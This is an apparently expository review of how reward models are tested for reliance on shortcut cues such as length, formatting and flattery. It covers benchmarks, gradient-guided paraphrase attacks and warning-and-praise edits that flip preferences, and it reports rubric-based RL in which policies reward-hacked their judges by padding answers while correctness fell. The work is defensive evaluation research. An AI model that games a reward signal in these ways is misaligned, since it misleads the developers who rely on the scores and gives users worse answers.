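Swapping the prompt tests whether the model checks that a response fits it. *RMGAP* (2026) describes a benchmark that pairs each of four responses with a realistic prompt to which it is the best answer. A model that ignored the prompt would always pick the same response and be right for one prompt in four. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, rescore each response under wrong prompts, a generic instruction and paraphrases of its own prompt. A good model's score should fall sharply under a wrong prompt and hardly change under a paraphrase. Passing shows that the model uses the prompt, but it may still choose by length between two relevant answers, a conditional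 shortcut that mismatched pairs do not remove.

Comparisons within a single prompt also can't detect anything that raises both scores equally. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that when two prompts differed only in a demographic attribute, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored the same response about 0.24 points higher, on average, under the white or male version. This doesn't affect a choice between two answers to one prompt, but it matters to a developer who filters a whole dataset by score. In one of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments, the model with the best pairwise accuracy selected responses that people had rated 0.118 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those selected by a model that had also learned each prompt's average rating.

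The most direct way to test whether a model still relies on a cue is to change the cue and leave the content alone. DynaCF (Liu et al.) uses two measures for weighting that also work here, the change in the margin after the edit and whether the preference flips. The model fails if the margin changes a lot or the preference flips. A pass applies only to the cue that was changed, and only if the edit preserved the content.

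A reversed-correlation test contains only pairs in which the better response has less of the cue. It is stricter than a test in which the cue is merely uninformative, such as the one Yang and colleagues ran. They added a flattering phrase to 80% of the better responses and 20% of the worse ones in training, then to 30% of both in testing. Accuracy on reversed pairs should be compared with accuracy on pairs in which the cue favours the better response. The model passes if the two are similar and fails if accuracy is much lower on the reversed pairs. Much lower accuracy on the other pairs suggests that the model has overcorrected.

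*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) made such a test by sorting RewardBench's pairs by whether the preferred response was longer or shorter. The reward model FsfairX was right on 95.1% of pairs where it was longer and 77.9% of pairs where it was shorter. Another model, GRM, appeared to pass with 89.9% and 89.3%, but on RM-Bench it scored 86.7% when style favoured the correct answer and 45.7% when style favoured the wrong one. Sorting existing pairs doesn't make the two groups equally difficult, and many of the shorter preferred responses in RewardBench may be easy cases, such as refusals of harmful requests.

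### A model that passes two tests and fails the third

Suppose a reward model has learned the conditional shortcut for length. A developer might see these results:

| Test | Accuracy | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out pairs, 80% with a longer winner | 82% | Looks fine |
| Prompt hidden | 51% | Pass |
| Prompt swapped: relevant response against one written for another prompt | 98% | Pass |
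| Length reversed: the shorter response is better | 30% | Fail |

The held-out score looks fine because the longer answer wins in most of those pairs. If that share is 80%, and the model is right on 95% of those pairs and 30% of the rest, it scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 30 = 82%. The model also passes the test with the prompt hidden because it rewards length only when an answer fits the question, and it can't measure fit without the question.

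The failure doesn't prove that length is the cause, since the shorter, better responses may also differ in tone or subject. The developer can check by padding the better response until the two are equally long. If the model then chooses the better response, length probably decided the original comparison.

### What the public benchmarks control

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is designed to separate style from substance. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, both right and wrong, so a reward model can't pick the right one by recognising a stronger writer's style. An uncensored model wrote the harmful answers. For chat questions, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers. For mathematics and code, they sampled many solutions and used answer keys and unit tests to find a right one and a wrong one. Each answer appears in three styles: concise, detailed, and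 detailed with Markdown formatting.

Pairing each of three right versions with each of three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per prompt, three at each level (easy, normal and hard). In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates superposition and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement". Adding a clause to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

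| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, best overall in 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX with a length correction | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |

The V2 figures come from a comparison that Wang and colleagues reproduce in their work on Patterning, and the FsfairX figures come from Shinoda and colleagues. FsfairX scored only 43.3% on hard pairs in the original study, so small differences between papers mean little.

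The newer models have improved on normal pairs as well as hard ones, so they have become better at judging content. By contrast, the correction in the bottom row estimates how much of each score depends on length and subtracts it. This raised hard accuracy by 30 points, lowered easy accuracy by 29 and left the overall average unchanged. The word-count weights in the Patterning study overcorrected in the same way.

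*Skill-RM* (2026) reports more recent averages, including 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Since the average weights the three levels equally, that model must be right on at least 78% of hard pairs. The best reward models therefore no longer fail this test outright, although the 8B Qwen3 version still loses 22 points when style favours the wrong answer.

reWordBench applies 28 changes to RewardBench's pairs, none of which should affect which response is better. Besides typos and paraphrases, they include templates, such as putting quotation marks around the text, and changes that target code, mathematics or safety. Wu and colleagues found that the most accurate of seven ordinary reward models lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

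Most of these changes apply to both responses, so a model can pass while still relying on a shortcut. For example, a model that chose responses by word count would keep nearly all of its choices after a few typos were added to each response. The benchmark mainly measures brittleness, and it exposes a shortcut only when a change alters the cue that the shortcut relies on, as swapping the answer formats does.

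Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give each response and its paraphrase similar scores. On ordinary chat pairs, the drop in accuracy after the changes shrank from 15.3 points to 7.9. Part of the improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs (90.5% instead of 93.6%), but accuracy on the changed pairs also rose, from 78.3% to 82.6%. On safety questions the drop shrank too, but accuracy on the changed pairs fell from 75.3% to 73.1%. A developer should look at both the drop and the accuracy on changed pairs, since the first can shrink while the second gets worse.

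*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of skills. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In five of the six domains, the model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong must exceed the spread among the right ones. Scores of 5 for "red", 3 for "green" and 2 for "brown" would meet the first requirement but not the second.

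Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led the 2025 table with an average of 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic (Focus) and 96.7% on safety, but 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on following precise instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". In June 2026, *Skill-RM* reported 85.0% for a judge built on Qwen3.5-27B, so the top score had risen by only 0.9 percentage points in a year.

The highest scores are also the hardest to interpret. *UNMASK* (2026) reports surface cues in RewardBench 2 itself. In Focus, length and formatting help to identify the rejected responses, and in Safety, an apologetic refusal almost perfectly predicts the right answer. Even in Ties, length helps somewhat to predict the label. Precise instruction following, where programs check the answers, probably shows more clearly what these models still can't do.

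### Searching for a change that reverses the choice

A benchmark applies the same changes to every model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), from ETH Zürich, describes a search aimed at each model's own weak points. A reward model is unstable on a pair if it first prefers the better response, then prefers the worse one after a change that would not alter a person's preference. The search for such changes works as follows:

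1. Find the words in each response to which the score is most sensitive, using the model's gradients.
2. Ask GPT-4o to replace those words without changing the meaning.
3. Recalculate the gradients on the new text and repeat until the preference reverses.

A simpler attack adds a warning to the better response and praise to the worse one. On a question about when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, a reward model at first scored the correct date, 2 August 1776, above 4 July. It scored 4 July higher when the correct answer ended with a warning that it might be harmful and the wrong one included a statement that it was helpful and safe. The search also found reversals in two leading Skywork-V2 models.

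Some of these reversals are weaker evidence against the model, because the edit may have made the response worse. One paraphrase of a gentle reply to someone who drinks to feel better begins with "Wow" and calls alcohol the person's "go-to for unwinding", and a careful reader might well think less of that version. A warning attached to an answer could also lower a person's opinion of the answer. The main results cover only pairs that the model first judged correctly and the search then reversed, so they show that reversals exist but not how common they are.

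The researchers then tried to repair the models with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features. On a harmlessness dataset, a small correction computed from these features restored the right choice for the Llama-based Skywork model on 81% of the reversed warning-and-praise pairs, but on only 21% of the paraphrased ones. Paraphrasing may be harder to correct because it can change an answer in many small ways, whereas a fixed phrase leaves a recognisable trace.

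### When a policy does the searching

Reinforcement learning carries out a similar search without anyone planning it. The policy (the language model being trained) tries many responses and learns to repeat those that score well. A cue that decides few pairs in a benchmark can then become common in the policy's answers.

A reward model's benchmark score only loosely predicts how well the policy trained with it will perform. Liu and colleagues found that policy performance correlated at 0.55 with RM-Bench scores and 0.21 with RewardBench scores, but this result is based on only four reward models. Malik and colleagues found that results can suffer badly when the reward model and the policy come from different model families, so the top model on a benchmark may be a poor choice for a policy from another family.

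Results can also depend on when training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares policies that learned from judges that reason in writing. The policy that learned from a specially trained judge peaked at a rating of 803, then fell to 501. At that same late step, the policy that learned from the untrained version of the judge was rated 542. When the judges answered without reasoning, the policy that learned from the trained judge stayed ahead throughout.

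The clearest evidence of what a policy does with leftover cues comes from rubric-based training, in which a judge checks each answer against a list of criteria and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and science questions, then compared the training judge's verdicts with those of three stronger models.

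With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Early in training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of GPT-4o-mini's judgments that the policy had newly met a medical criterion. By the end, that share had risen to 65%. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The problem persisted with the better judge because the rubric itself was incomplete. The panel preferred the trained medical policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

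About 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of presence criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the correctness and omission criteria slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing what a good answer should mention. Mahmoud and colleagues call the link between the imbalance in weights and the fall in quality a correlation, since they did not train on a rubric with different weights.

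*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests another explanation, that the problem comes from adding up the scores for each criterion. When scores are added, a response that fails to send a patient to hospital can make up for it by reminding them to drink water. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, then scored it on coverage, using the kind of criteria used in training, and on appropriateness, using physicians' criteria that training never used.

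| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, each group all-or-nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The protocol-level rubric rewrites each group as one stage of a medical consultation and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit for that stage. Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none, so how the criteria are combined matters. But even the best version stayed far below the untrained model. Credit still adds up across groups, so the policy can gain by adding material. The effect also depends on the subject, since the ordinary sum raised appropriateness in writing tasks by 16.0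 points.

The researchers found the problem before any training by using a version of the cue-change test. They edited the untrained model's answers and recorded how the summed reward changed. Naming an item from the checklist without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A developer could run the same test on an ordinary reward model with little effort.

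### What this means for balanced data

Neither rubric study trained a reward model on preference pairs, so applying their results to balanced data is an inference. Balancing controls only the cues the designer measured, and only within the range of responses in the dataset, which a policy can leave. The policy trained on summed criteria replied to "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters. If the responses in the training pairs are a few hundred words long, they contain little information about how to score such a long answer, even if length doesn't predict which response in a pair wins.

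Balanced pairs can also teach a model to reward a response simply for including more information. If an editor makes most of the losing responses by deleting a fact, the better response usually contains more information, and adding padded losers to even out the length doesn't change that. A designer could include losers that add a plausible false claim, recommend an unnecessary test or bury the main advice under other correct advice. Such pairs should penalize harmful additions, which the rubrics mostly failed to do.

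Policies trained with RRM wrote shorter answers and won more comparisons, which is some evidence that the benefits of better data survive moderate optimisation. Those results come from DPO and from choosing among at most 64 answers. Long reinforcement learning is a harder test, and damage can appear early. In a rerun of the medical experiment, appropriateness under the summed reward fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps.

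Studies of balanced data have mostly reported the finished policy's win rate and answer length, so it remains unclear which other cues become more common in its answers once the balanced ones no longer raise its reward. Researchers could train a reward model on data that balances some cues but not others, then train a policy against it for several hundred steps and measure both sets of cues along the way. They would also need judges that had not been trained on the same preference data, because a judge with the reward model's biases would rate the new shortcut as an improvement.
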